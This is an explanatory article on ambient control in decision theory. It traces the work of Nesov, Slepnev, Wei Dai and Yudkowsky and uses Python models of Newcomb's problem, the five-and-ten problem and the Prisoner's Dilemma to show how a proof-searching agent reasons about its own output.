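# Ambient control as a model of how an agent's decision shapes its environment

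## A deterministic agent inside a deterministic world

Ambient control is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions given what it wants. The agent here is a computer program, and it has ambient control over anything whose properties can be inferred from statements about the program's own output, wherever that thing is. The name comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, where most of the early work on the subject appeared. Nesov called the decision theory that studies this kind of control "ambient decision theory." His agent proves statements about what follows from each output it might give, then gives the output with the best proved consequence.

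### A control problem with nothing to adjust

Setting the dial on a greenhouse heater is an ordinary control problem. The dial setting is a number x, the temperature is a known function f(x), and the gardener wants about 20 degrees, so she looks for the x that brings f(x) closest to 20. Both the variable and the function are given. Nesov remarks that without them, the problem looks meaningless.

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes two deterministic programs, `agent()` and `world()`. `agent()` returns a whole number that stands for an action. `world()` calls `agent()` somewhere in its code and returns the utility, a number that measures how good the result is. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so there is no uncertainty about how anything works. The task is to write a single `agent()` that makes `world()` return as high a value as possible,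 for many different worlds, without knowing in advance which world it will be in.

Neither program takes any input, so both are constant programs, meaning that each has one result, fixed by its code alone. A program `square(x)` that multiplies its input by itself computes a function. It returns 9 for 3 and 49 for 7, and one can sensibly ask what it returns for 8. A program `seven_squared()` that takes no input and multiplies 7 by 7 is constant, and asking what it would return if 7 times 7 were 50 sounds like nonsense. The agent's question about itself has much the same form. The agent wants to know what one constant program would return if another constant program returned something that, quite possibly, it does not return.

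Nesov argues that the call to `agent()` inside `world()` does not count as a variable, because one can replace it with the full text of the agent's program. The result is one longer program in which no part is marked as adjustable.

A reader of Slepnev's post similarly suggested that a function would capture what the agent cares about better than a program, because many programs compute the same function. Nesov replied that `world()` defines a single value, not a function, and that how the program defines that value matters, but the value itself does not. One program might compute 1,000,000 from the agent's decision, and another might just contain the number. Both return the same value, but only the first gives the agent anything to reason about.

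Access to the source code isn't enough for the agent to learn the result of `world()` either. If the agent ran `world()`, it would at some point call `agent()`, which would start running `world()` again, and neither would ever finish. Nesov makes the more general point that code can determine a result without the agent being able to work it out. The agent knows some logical facts and can infer more, but perhaps not enough. It usually can't infer whether a statement about its own decision, such as "`agent()` returns 1", is true, but it can make that statement true by returning 1, and whatever follows from the statement then becomes true too.

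In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had already argued that every deterministic chooser is in roughly this position. A decision program can produce only one output, but it cannot produce that output directly. It has to suppose various outputs, work out what would follow from each, and compare them. All but one of these suppositions are false, and the program cannot determine which one is true until it has finished. Yudkowsky's examples are simple planning programs whose programmer supplies a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state of the world, whereas Slepnev's agent is given no such rule.

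The model leaves out chance and observation, and readers asked about both. It doesn't require nature to be deterministic, because the question of how a fixed program can control anything arises for deterministic programs whether or not nature is one of them. One commenter under Nesov's post said that random numbers in nature are only numbers we lack the computing power to predict, so a full model needs no randomness, but that view of physics is contestable. To handle observation, Nesov proposed treating a choice that depends on what the agent sees as one unconditional choice of a policy. The agent remains a constant program, but its single output is itself a program with inputs, such as "if you see this, do that".

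### Newcomb's problem

This literature's recurring example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor studies an agent and sets out two boxes. The first holds 1,000. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in the second if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this and chooses after the predictor has finished.

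| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the second box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that treats the prediction as fixed compares the payoffs within each column of the table. In the left column, taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 and taking one yields 1,000,000. In the right column, taking both yields 1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Taking both yields 1,000 more in either column, so the agent takes both. Because the predictor is reliable, the agent nearly always leaves with 1,000.

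Causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because a choice made now cannot cause an earlier prediction. Many philosophers agree. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends taking both even when the boxes are transparent, while granting that almost all who take one box get a million and most who take both get 1,000. He thinks the people with the million chose irrationally. The opposing camp, including everyone in the line of research that led to ambient control, takes the difference in winnings as a sign that the reasoning for taking both boxes is flawed.

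Suppose the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor works by computing what `agent()` returns. The two computations cannot disagree, so the cells worth 1,001,000 and 0 never occur, and only 1,000,000 and 1,000 remain. The same code has already settled both the prediction and the action. The trouble might be that an agent that reads the table by columns holds the prediction fixed but lets its action vary, and so compares each possible outcome with an impossible one. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless decision theory* traces this habit to causal decision theory, which places the agent outside its model of the world and has the agent's decision enter that model as though nothing had caused it.

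An agent inside its own world therefore needs a principled way to determine what varies with its decision. The problem statement doesn't specify this, because it describes two deterministic programs and contains no variable. This doesn't prove that taking one box is rational. A defender of causal decision theory can say that the past should be held fixed while the action varies, because the action is what the agent is deciding.

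### Who contributed what

Yudkowsky's own answer was timeless decision theory, which forum members discussed for some time before he published an account of it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon and combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. Yudkowsky (2009) then listed the theory's starting ideas in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* on 19 August. His one-sentence version is that the agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, not merely one physical act. He represented the computation in a causal diagram. Nesov credits him with the idea that a decision can control the environment through more points than the agent's "actual location".

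Wei Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent never explicitly revises its probabilities when it receives information. He imagined a decision program S that cares about how certain other programs run. Some of them call S as a subroutine, so S's output obviously affects them. Others call a different subroutine that is logically equivalent to S, and he counted the effects on these as consequences of S's choice too. For each output it might give, S forms a probability distribution over the ways the programs could run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. The probabilities, and so the predicted consequences of each output, come from a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that Wei Dai assumed but did not specify. He said openly that reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts was an unsolved problem.

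Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the forum as cousin_it, replaced the module with proof, first for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The programs in his *AI cooperation in practice* have access to each other's source code and search for proofs about what they will return. He then generalized the method into the `agent()` and `world()` model, which he posted on 12 August 2010.

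The idea of ambient control and its name are Nesov's, although his *Controlling Constant Programs* appeared on 5 September 2010, more than three weeks after Slepnev's post gave the first explicit algorithm. Slepnev claimed priority only for his specific formalization. He wrote that it built on Nesov's idea, which built on Wei Dai's theory, which built on Yudkowsky's. His post expanded an email to a decision theory mailing list, and Nesov's idea evidently circulated among these people before either man wrote a full post. Nesov took Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem as his main example. He valued the Prisoner's Dilemma programs because they showed that an agent can find the proofs it needs in a nontrivial case.

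In the comments under the August post, Nesov observed that `world()` amounts to a fixed definition of what the agent values, and that a set of axioms could serve in place of a program. Slepnev replied that he had kept the first of these ideas out of his post and would rather Nesov and Wei Dai wrote about such things. Nesov did so on 7 October 2010, in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*. In later academic work on related programs, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used provability logic, a formal account of what a theory can prove about its own proofs, to study players that read each other's source code.

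### The logic that the agent needs

An agent that decides by proof needs a formal theory, which consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual choice here is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the natural numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it line by line. For example, two axioms of Peano arithmetic are that x + 0 = x and that x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y. Since 1 is the successor of 0, it follows that 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0, which is the successor of 1, which is 2.

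Arithmetic can also express claims about programs, because numbers can encode a program and the steps of its run. This makes "`agent()` returns 1" a statement about numbers. If the program does halt and return 1, the statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, because one can in effect write out the run. Nesov relies on this standard result in the discussion of his October post. The agent itself may never find the proof, because at some point it has to stop searching and act.

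A theory is consistent if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it. In Peano arithmetic one can prove that 0 and 1 differ, so adding the axiom 0 = 1 makes the theory inconsistent.

The agent's proofs concern statements of the form "P implies Q", where "implies" means material implication. Such a statement is false only when P is true and Q is false. Unlike in ordinary speech, P and Q need not be connected. If P is false, the implication is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. For example, "6 is odd implies 6 is greater than 1,000" and "6 is odd implies 6 is less than 1,000" are both vacuously true.

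This makes it hard for an agent to compare its options. Suppose `agent()` returns 1. Then "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`" is true, but so is "`agent()==2` implies `world()==0`", as is the same statement with any other value. The agent therefore can't learn anything about the action it doesn't take from whether such a statement is true. If implications are to guide its choice, it has to rely on which ones it can prove. A commenter on Slepnev's post called the difference between truth and provability the heart of decision theory.

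Proofs can guide an agent's decision only if its theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. If an agent has proved both that 0 = 1 and that 0 ≠ 1, it can infer from 0 = 1 that "0 = 1 or `world()` returns a billion", since an "or" statement needs only one true half. Because it has also proved that 0 ≠ 1, it can then conclude that `world()` returns a billion. It can prove in the same way that `world()` returns any other number.

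Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that its search will never find such a contradiction.

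## Choosing by proving what each action implies

Running `world()` would send the agent into an endless loop, so Slepnev's agent never runs it. It reasons about the code of the two programs instead. A standard programming trick called quining lets a program work with a copy of its own code, so the agent can reason about itself too. The algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* goes as follows:

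1. Check every proof in the agent's theory, here Peano arithmetic, up to a fixed maximum length, the proof limit.
2. Record each theorem of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world()==U`", where A is an action and U is a utility.
3. Find the recorded theorem with the largest U.
4. Return the A in that theorem.

The agent needs no insight to check every proof, because a proof is a string of symbols. It can list all strings up to the limit and discard those that break a rule. The list is finite, so the search always ends. One reader worried that the agent would never halt if `world()` made two copies of it play against each other. Slepnev replied that the agent only looks for proofs and never calls itself.

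No real computer could finish a useful search, though. A language with 50 symbols has more than 10^169 strings of 100 symbols, and a formal proof about even a short program is far longer than that. Slepnev agreed that the method is completely impractical. He suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, instead of searching for them.

The algorithm also needs a rule for when the search finds no theorem of the right form. Slepnev proposed returning zero or a random action. Nesov suggested letting the agent use unproved assumptions. The agent would prove statements of the form "X and `agent()==A` together imply `world()==U`", and give more weight to those with a shorter X. Slepnev pointed out that X could be a contradiction, which implies any utility, and Nesov conceded the point.

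### Newcomb's problem as a program

This is Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, written out in full Python. Action 1 takes only the second box, and action 2 takes both.

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent() == 2:
        box2 = 0
    else:
        box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box1 + box2
    else:
        return box2
```

The upper call to `agent()` represents the prediction, which determines what goes into the second box, and the lower call represents the agent's action, which determines which boxes the agent gets.

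Suppose `agent()` returns 2. Then the upper test succeeds, so `box2` is 0. The lower test also succeeds, so `world()` returns 1000 + 0. This proves "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`".

Now suppose `agent()` returns 1. Since 1 is not 2, the upper test fails and `box2` is 1,000,000. The lower test fails too, so `world()` returns only the contents of the second box. This proves "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1000000`".

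Both proofs are short and use only the fact that `agent()` is a constant program, so its two calls return the same number. The supposition "`agent()` returns 2" is about the program rather than a single call, so it applies to both the prediction and the action. An agent that reads Newcomb's table by columns would in effect change the lower call and leave the upper one alone. Slepnev's agent cannot do that. It compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

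A reader asked why the agent needs proofs, since it could replace both calls to `agent()` with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and see which result is higher. Slepnev admitted that proofs add little when every call is explicit. They help when the dependence is hidden, for instance when the predictor runs different code that provably returns the same result. But his main aim was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider actions it won't take.

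Since the agent returns 1, the implication about returning 2 is vacuously true. A reader might worry that the agent's whole decision depends on such vacuous truths.

It doesn't, because the agent acts on "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1000000`", and by returning 1 it makes the premise of that implication true. If Peano arithmetic proves nothing false about these programs, the conclusion is then true too, so `world()` returns 1,000,000. The same holds for any world. The agent makes the premise of the theorem with the largest U true, and `world()` returns that U. Nesov remarked that an agent that proves the implication and then acts on it has in effect concluded that `world()==1000000` was true all along.

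### Moral arguments

Nesov calls a proved statement of this kind a moral argument. It links actions to outcomes, and the agent's program responds to a proof of it by taking a particular action. "Moral" here means little more than that the statement gives a reason to act. In his example, the two Newcomb implications joined with "and" form a moral argument for returning 1.

A moral argument such as "returning 1 implies a million and returning 2 implies a thousand" does not logically imply anything about what `agent()` returns. A badly written agent could prove both implications and return 2 anyway. One reader therefore assumed that the agent must have an extra axiom that lets it deduce its action. Nesov replied that it needs none, because its program is simply written to act on the argument.

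Adding the axiom would lead to a contradiction, as another reader's proposal showed. He wanted to write the whole problem as a set of axioms, including one for maximizing utility: if one action implies a higher utility than another, the agent does not take the other. Applied to Newcomb's problem, this axiom and the two implications prove that `agent()` does not return 2. This makes "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000000000`" provable too, because its premise is false. A billion is more than a million, so the same axiom also proves that `agent()` does not return 1. The agent has to return 1 or 2, so the axioms contradict each other.

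Nesov concluded that the theory in which the agent looks for arguments should not include the rule connecting arguments to actions. An outside observer can use the rule to check whether the agent is doing well, but the agent can't use it while working out how the outcome depends on its decision.

Even with the rule left out of the axioms, Peano arithmetic can still describe the code of `agent()`, which contains the rule. So it takes a further argument to show that the same collapse won't happen.

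### Why the consequences appear consistent

Nesov gives the example of an agent that proves both "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==2000`" to show what would go wrong. Suppose this happens in Newcomb's problem.

1. If `agent()` returns 2, then `world()` returns both 1000 and 2000, so 1000 = 2000.
2. Arithmetic disproves 1000 = 2000, so the theory proves that `agent()` does not return 2.
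3. An implication with a disproved premise is provable whatever its conclusion. The theory therefore proves "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000000000`".
4. The agent's search finds this theorem, so the largest U it records is at least a billion.
5. The agent returns the action that goes with the largest U. If that action is 2, the theory was wrong to prove that `agent()` does not return 2. If it is 1, the theory was wrong to prove that returning 1 implies at least a billion, because `world()` pays only a million for it.

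In both cases Peano arithmetic has proved something false. If it proves only truths about these programs, the agent can't find two different utilities for the same action. The argument works for any world, provided the number in step 3 is larger than anything `world()` can return.

Slepnev gave a short version of this argument. If an agent could derive a contradiction from one of its options, it would "imagine" that this option yields unlimited utility. It would then choose the option, making true a statement that its theory had disproved.

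One of the argument's premises is that the theory is sound about the two programs, meaning that whatever it proves about their results is true. If both programs halt, consistency is enough for this, because Peano arithmetic can then prove their actual results, and a proof of any other result would contradict them.

The agent can't prove this premise. One reader asked why the agent doesn't notice that it has found the two Newcomb theorems, infer that it will return 1, and so disprove `agent()==2`. He then answered that the agent would first have to know that no theorem with a higher utility will turn up later in the search. This follows if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The agent also can't reach the proof that writes out its entire run, because the run includes checking every proof up to the limit.

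The search also has to be exhaustive, because step 4 assumes that the agent will find a proof of the billion-utility theorem if one exists within the limit. An agent that stops at the first theorem it finds for each action might never find that proof. Slepnev (2012) shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory) that an agent that accepts a single valid proof from a badly chosen source can get 5 when it could have had 10.

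The argument also needs some room below the limit, because steps 1 to 3 add a few lines to the two conflicting proofs. If those proofs already take up nearly the whole limit, the extended proof won't fit, and the agent will never find the proof of the billion. So the argument rules out only conflicts that arise comfortably below the limit.

Finally, the implications that anyone can read off the code of `world()` have to be provable within the limit. Otherwise the agent might have no theorem for some action. When all these premises hold, each action has only one provable consequence, except possibly at the edge of the limit, and it is the one the code suggests.

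The method also requires that `agent()` affect `world()` only through the value it returns, not through how it computes that value. A reader illustrated the difference with an agent that writes its answer on a sheet of paper. What happens next could depend on the agent's thoughts, its handwriting, or only the number it wrote. Slepnev's method is meant only for the last case. If `world()` could inspect the code of `agent()`, it could penalize this particular algorithm, and then no program would do well in every world.

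*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, formalizes two of these conditions. A universe is "behavioral" if any two agents that take the same action in it get the same utility. It is "transparent" if the theory can prove the correct implication for each action. The paper's agent needs no limit on proof length because it consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof of any length. No ordinary program can do this.

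To the agent, each action seems to lead to a coherent world; in Nesov's words, the consequences "appear consistent". In Newcomb's problem, the agent derives `world()==1000` from the supposition that it returns 2. Given the actual code, `world()==1000` is false and can even be disproved, but the agent doesn't discover this in its search. A faster computer wouldn't help, because a higher limit also makes the agent's run longer. Whether these implications should be called counterfactuals is a separate question.

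### Five or ten

*A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) uses a simpler world than Newcomb's problem, whose predictor can distract from the basic mechanism. The world returns 5 if the agent returns 1, and 10 otherwise, so an agent choosing between 1 and 2 should return 2.

It isn't obvious that a proof-searching agent will choose well. It might prove that "`agent()==2` implies `world()==0`" and return 1 for that reason. The implication is then true because its premise is false, so the agent has made a bad choice without believing anything false.

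An exhaustive search for the largest utility prevents this. The plain implications "`agent()==1` implies `world()==5`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==10`" both have proofs within the limit, so the largest U that the agent finds is at least 10. To return 1, the agent would have to find a theorem "`agent()==1` implies `world()==U`" with a U of at least 10. But if it returned 1, the premise would be true and `world()` would return 5, so the theorem would be false. A sound theory has no false theorems, so the agent returns 2 and gets 10.

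The search could find the misleading theorem about 0 without harm, because the agent also has the theorem about 10 and acts on the theorem with the highest number. A commenter under Slepnev's 2012 post worked out that a search with a large enough limit will also find the proofs that aren't misleading. Slepnev answered that these proofs "kill" the misleading ones, and that this was the idea behind the 2010 algorithm.

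This proof never uses the premise about spare room below the limit. That premise matters for the claim that an untaken action has only one consequence, but the agent can choose well without it. The agent also doesn't need the plain implication for the worse action. If it has found "`agent()==2` implies `world()==10`" and its theory is sound, it will get at least 10. In general, the agent gets the best utility that any action offers if it can find the plain implication for the best action within its limit.

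Soundness without that implication is not enough. One reader described a world that returns 1000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action. In his example, the agent relies on a source of true statements instead of a proof search, and the source supplies only two: "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==5`". The agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both statements are then true, the first vacuously because the agent did not return 1.

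So the size of the limit matters a great deal. If the branch that returns 10 first runs a long calculation, the proof of "`agent()==2` implies `world()==10`" gets longer, and a limit that was large enough before may be too small. The agent has no general way of knowing how large is large enough. Slepnev came to see this as a flaw, and in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) he called the limit a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the world program alone.

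Because `world()` has only one result, it may be unclear what makes one action "better" than another. Slepnev answered that people studying the problem can see where `agent()` ends and the rest of `world()` begins, even if the agent can't. They can replace `agent()` with different programs and compare what `world()` returns. By that standard, a program that returns 2 does better here than one that returns 1.

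### How an agent can control a fixed output

A fatalist will say that the agent's work is pointless because the code of `world()` already determines that it returns 10, which leaves the agent nothing to control.

Nesov replies that the agent determines its output even though it usually can't infer it. The consistency argument explains why it can't. Suppose the agent could prove that it returns 2, with some room to spare below the limit. It could then prove that it does not return 1, and so that returning 1 implies a utility of a billion, and it would return 1. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof within the agent's reach. But an observer outside the program who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove in a few lines that the agent returns 2, as the argument about 5 and 10 does.

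Because `world()` calls `agent()`, the agent's search for proofs and comparison of utilities are among the steps that produce the result of `world()`. So the fatalist is also wrong to speak as if that result came before the agent's deliberation. These steps are settled in advance only in the sense that the whole calculation is.

Nesov later defended the same view with the example of a calculator. Someone types in 71 + 12, and the calculator prints 83. The laws of physics fix what the circuits do, but the sum still determines the answer. If ten calculators do the same sum, it determines all ten answers. Nesov takes a decision to be an abstract computation like the sum. The agent's body carries out the computation, and a predictor may carry it out as well, but the computation determines the result in both cases. On this view, an agent that takes both boxes thereby determines the prediction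 that it will take both.

His opponent in that exchange objected that nobody discusses whether a calculator should print 83 or 84. If an agent's decision is as fixed as a sum, discussing what the agent should do seems just as pointless. The objection is fair for the calculator, which doesn't weigh options when it adds. Nesov answered that choosing is a process inside the computation. If someone copied a person's mind into a computer, the copy would be a fixed algorithm, but it would still have to think about its options and settle on one, and it wouldn't know the result until it had.

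This is a form of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be real even if the laws of nature fix its outcome. Someone who thinks a real choice requires more than one open future will not accept it, and Slepnev's algorithm can't settle that dispute. But the algorithm does show that a program can compare the consequences of several options and act on the comparison without ever finding that only one option was possible.

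The agent controls `world()` only in the sense that different results follow from different statements about what `agent()` returns. If `world()` returned 7 regardless, the agent could prove both "`agent()==1` implies `world()==7`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==7`", and its choice would make no difference. This kind of control doesn't require the agent to change anything, because there was never another result of `world()` to replace. In Newcomb's problem, no signal travels back from the action to the prediction.

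Similarly, saying that the agent "could" return 1 means only that its search links a consequence to returning 1 and that the agent weighs this consequence against the others.

Slepnev claimed this only for what an agent could do itself. When a reader asked whether the statement "our universe could have a green sky" would now be meaningless, Slepnev said that someone might find another way to apply "could" to the world. He also warned that an agent A which reasons in the same way about another agent B "will fail miserably". The consistency argument suggests why. If A proved that it would not take some action, it would then prove an enormous utility for that action and take it, so a sound theory gives A no such proof. This argument doesn't apply to B's actions, so A may well be able to prove that B returns 1, and then that B's returning 2 would imply anything.

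## How the agent's choice reaches copies and predictors

Slepnev warned about an agent A that supposes various actions for another agent B and compares the consequences. A can avoid this problem by supposing only its own actions and proving what B does in each case. This works if B's action depends on A's in a way that A can prove. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is the simplest example of such a B. Slepnev's program represents the prediction as a second call to `agent()`, which makes the dependence obvious, but a predictor would more likely run its own code. Nesov rewrote the program to allow for this.

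### A predictor with different code

In Nesov's `world2()`, a separate constant program, `agent2()`, makes the prediction. It returns the same number as `agent()`, but its code may look nothing like the agent's.

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    if agent2() == 2:
        box2 = 0
    else:
        box2 = 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box1 + box2
    else:
        return box2
```

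The agent's choice also determines the prediction, because `agent2()` returns whatever `agent()` returns. A search for the agent's name would miss this, since the code calls `agent()` only in the line that determines which boxes the agent gets. An agent that concludes it controls only that line will treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes, because doing so looks better by 1,000. It then finds the second box empty and gets 1,000. Searching for the agent's full code instead of its name wouldn't help, because the code of `agent2()` is different.

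The next version, `world3(action)`, poses the same problem as `world2()`, and an agent that returns 2 still gets only 1,000. Returning 2 is more tempting here, though. The code is the same except that the lower test now reads `if action == 2`, and the agent knows from the problem statement that its output becomes the value of `action`. This looks like the greenhouse heater, with a variable to set and a function that turns each setting into an outcome. Returning 2 seems better because `world3(2)` is 1,000 higher than `world3(1)`, whatever `agent2()` returns.

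Nesov calls this mistake explicit dependence bias. An agent with this bias relies on the link between action and outcome that the problem statement states explicitly, and neglects links it would have to infer. In `world3(action)`, the explicit link runs through the parameter. The link through the prediction is hidden in the code of `agent2()`, but it affects the outcome just as much.

Nesov's remedy is to remove the parameter. The program `world3'()` takes no input and returns `world3(agent())`. Writing out the code of `world3` in full, with `agent()` in place of `action`, gives `world2()` again. Nesov describes this as "plugging in" the parameters and "forgetting about the seams". The agent then has to work out every dependence for itself.

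The agent loses little by discarding a true statement about its influence, because the call to `agent()` is still in the code and the agent can prove the same link again. Nesov makes the stronger claim that relying on a stated dependence does harm. That seems right only if the agent mistakes the stated link for its whole influence. Otherwise, it could keep the link and look for others. A causal diagram can also show one decision acting at several points, but someone has to draw them in. A defender of causal decision theory would object to the word "bias", because the parameter carries the only causal link from the action to the payoff.

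### Proving that two programs agree

An agent that searches for proofs about `world2()` can find the hidden dependence as follows:

1. Prove from the code of the two programs that `agent()==agent2()`.
2. Suppose that `agent()==1`. By step 1, `agent2()==1` as well, so the upper test fails and `box2` is 1,000,000. The lower test also fails, so `world2()` returns 1,000,000. This proves "`agent()==1` implies `world2()==1000000`".
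3. Suppose that `agent()==2`. By step 1, `agent2()==2` as well, so `box2` is 0. The lower test succeeds, so `world2()` returns 1,000. This proves "`agent()==2` implies `world2()==1000`".
4. Return 1, the action with the higher utility.

Only step 1 is new. Without it, the code shows only that returning 1 yields either 0 or 1,000,000, and that returning 2 yields either 1,000 or 1,001,000. Neither statement assigns a single utility to an action, so the agent can't use either.

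Step 1 is possible even though the agent normally can't prove what it will return, because it can prove that two programs return the same number without knowing the number. Adding a column of figures from the top gives the same total as adding it from the bottom, and one can know this without doing either sum. Similarly, `agent2()` might run the agent's own search in reverse order, starting with the longest proofs. Both programs check the same proofs and so record the same theorems. If they also break ties in the same way, they return the same action. The proof of this is short however long the searches take, and it doesn't depend on what they find.

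A small change to `agent2()` can prevent the agent from completing step 1. Suppose `agent2()` runs the same search but stops at nine tenths of the agent's proof limit. The two programs then return the same number unless the agent finds a better theorem among the longest proofs. To rule this out, the agent could check all of those proofs, but writing out that check would take far more space than the limit allows. Or it could argue that a consistent theory contains no such theorem, but it can't prove that its theory is consistent. So the two programs may always agree without the agent being able to prove it. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev accepts that the equivalence must be derivable from the program as a whole. He calls this a very strong condition, though one that a program can meet. A predictor with a much shorter search than the agent's causes a different problem,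 since the agent may be able to work out the prediction before it acts.

Programs could also recognize their copies by comparing text, which is much easier than proving anything. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* discusses a program called CliqueBot, which does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and describes such arrangements as extremely fragile. If someone from another community writes a CliqueBot that differs even in one variable name, the texts don't match. Such differences don't affect a proof that two programs return the same number.

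### A world that never mentions the agent

The remaining call to `agent()` in `world2()` isn't necessary either. In a comment under Slepnev's post, Nesov described a version of Newcomb's problem in which one program, `agent1()`, produces the action and another, `agent2()`, produces the prediction. The agent knows its own code in a third form, `agent3()`, which doesn't appear in the world program.

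The agent now has to prove two equalities, `agent1()==agent3()` and `agent2()==agent3()`. After that it can reason as before. If `agent3()` returns 1, so do the other two programs, and the world returns 1,000,000. If `agent3()` returns 2, the world returns 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1.

A world program might describe a robot circuit by circuit, while the agent that controls the robot has only its own source code as a description of itself. The agent would then have to prove that those circuits compute its decision before it could conclude that its decision moves the robot's arm. It would need the same kind of proof to learn that its decision controls a predictor. Neither connection is more basic than the other, which is what Nesov means when he writes that "a priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere". Part of the agent's work is to find out what its decision affects.

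### Replacing calls with constants

Slepnev had conceded that when every call to the agent is visible, the agent doesn't need proofs, because it can replace each call with a constant and run the world program. A reader of Nesov's post proposed the same shortcut for Newcomb's problem, and Nesov referred him to `world2()`.

In `world2()`, the substitution replaces the call to `agent()` and leaves `agent2()` alone. The prediction is therefore the same in both test runs, so the agent in effect compares actions within one column of Newcomb's table. Action 2 yields 1,000 more whatever the prediction is. An agent that uses this method returns 2, and so does a predictor that matches it, so the agent gets 1,000.

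The test runs might not finish, because a predictor that runs `world2()` to predict the agent's action will loop forever. In the version with `agent1()` and `agent2()`, the agent finds no call to its own code, so it has nothing to replace.

One could repair the method by having the agent first prove which programs return the same number as it does, then replace all of them with constants. An agent that did this would also get the million in `world2()`. Once it has proved all the equalities, it can compare the actions by running the world with the constants in place, which may be much quicker than searching for the remaining proofs.

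Another program's output can also be linked to the agent's without being equal to it. A program might always return the opposite of the agent's action, in which case the agent would have to replace that program with 2 when testing action 1. Another might respond to only one of the agent's actions. The search for implications covers all such cases without a separate rule for each, if the proofs are short enough.

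### Cooperating with a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same algorithm can act differently against different opponents. Action 1 is cooperating and action 2 is defecting. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The program below returns the agent's payoff, and `other()` is the opponent.

```
def world():
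    if agent() == 1 and other() == 1:
        return 3
    if agent() == 1 and other() == 2:
        return 0
    if agent() == 2 and other() == 1:
        return 5
    return 1
```

Suppose first that the agent can prove `agent()==other()`. If `agent()` returns 1, so does `other()`, and the first test succeeds, which proves "`agent()==1` implies `world()==3`". If `agent()` returns 2, so does `other()`, and all three tests fail, which proves "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1`". Because 3 is greater than 1, the agent cooperates by returning 1. Its opponent returns the same action, so each player gets 3.

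The opponent could instead be a program whose only line is `return 2`. Forum members call such a program a "defection rock" because, like a rock, it cannot respond. The agent can prove `other()==2` from that line. If `agent()` returns 1, the second test succeeds and `world()` returns 0. If `agent()` returns 2, `world()` returns 1. The agent compares 0 with 1 and defects.

| What the agent can prove about `other()` | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting | What the agent does |
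|---|---|---|---|
| It returns the same action as `agent()` | 3 | 1 | Cooperates |
| It always defects | 0 | 1 | Defects |
| It always cooperates | 3 | 5 | Defects |
| It returns the opposite action to `agent()` | 0 | 5 | Defects |

The agent cooperates only with the copy. Its algorithm looks for the action with the highest proved utility, and against a copy that action is cooperation, so it needs no special rule for copies. The agent doesn't cooperate out of goodwill or to reward kindness, since it defects against a program that always cooperates.

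The usual argument for defecting is that it yields more whatever the opponent does, 5 rather than 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. The agent reasons this way against a program that ignores it. Against a provable copy, the agent can prove that defecting yields 1 but can't prove that it yields 5, so it never compares 5 with 3.

### Problems the method can handle

In every row of the table, the opponent's action is either fixed or a function of the agent's own action. Slepnev calls such problems "fair". Yudkowsky had already described them as problems in which the other agents' decisions are functions of one argument, the agent's own choice. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to which action the agent takes, not to how the agent reached its decision, which Yudkowsky calls the agent's "ritual of cognition". Benson-Tilsen's "behavioral"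 condition expresses much the same idea.

A world isn't fair in this sense if it inspects the agent's code or measures its running time. For example, a predictor might fill the second box only if the agent takes one box and answers within a second. Slepnev's agent checks every proof up to its limit, so it would take far too long and find the box empty. A program that immediately returned 1 would get the million. Proving that slow agents get nothing wouldn't help Slepnev's agent, because it would already have taken too long by the time it found the proof.

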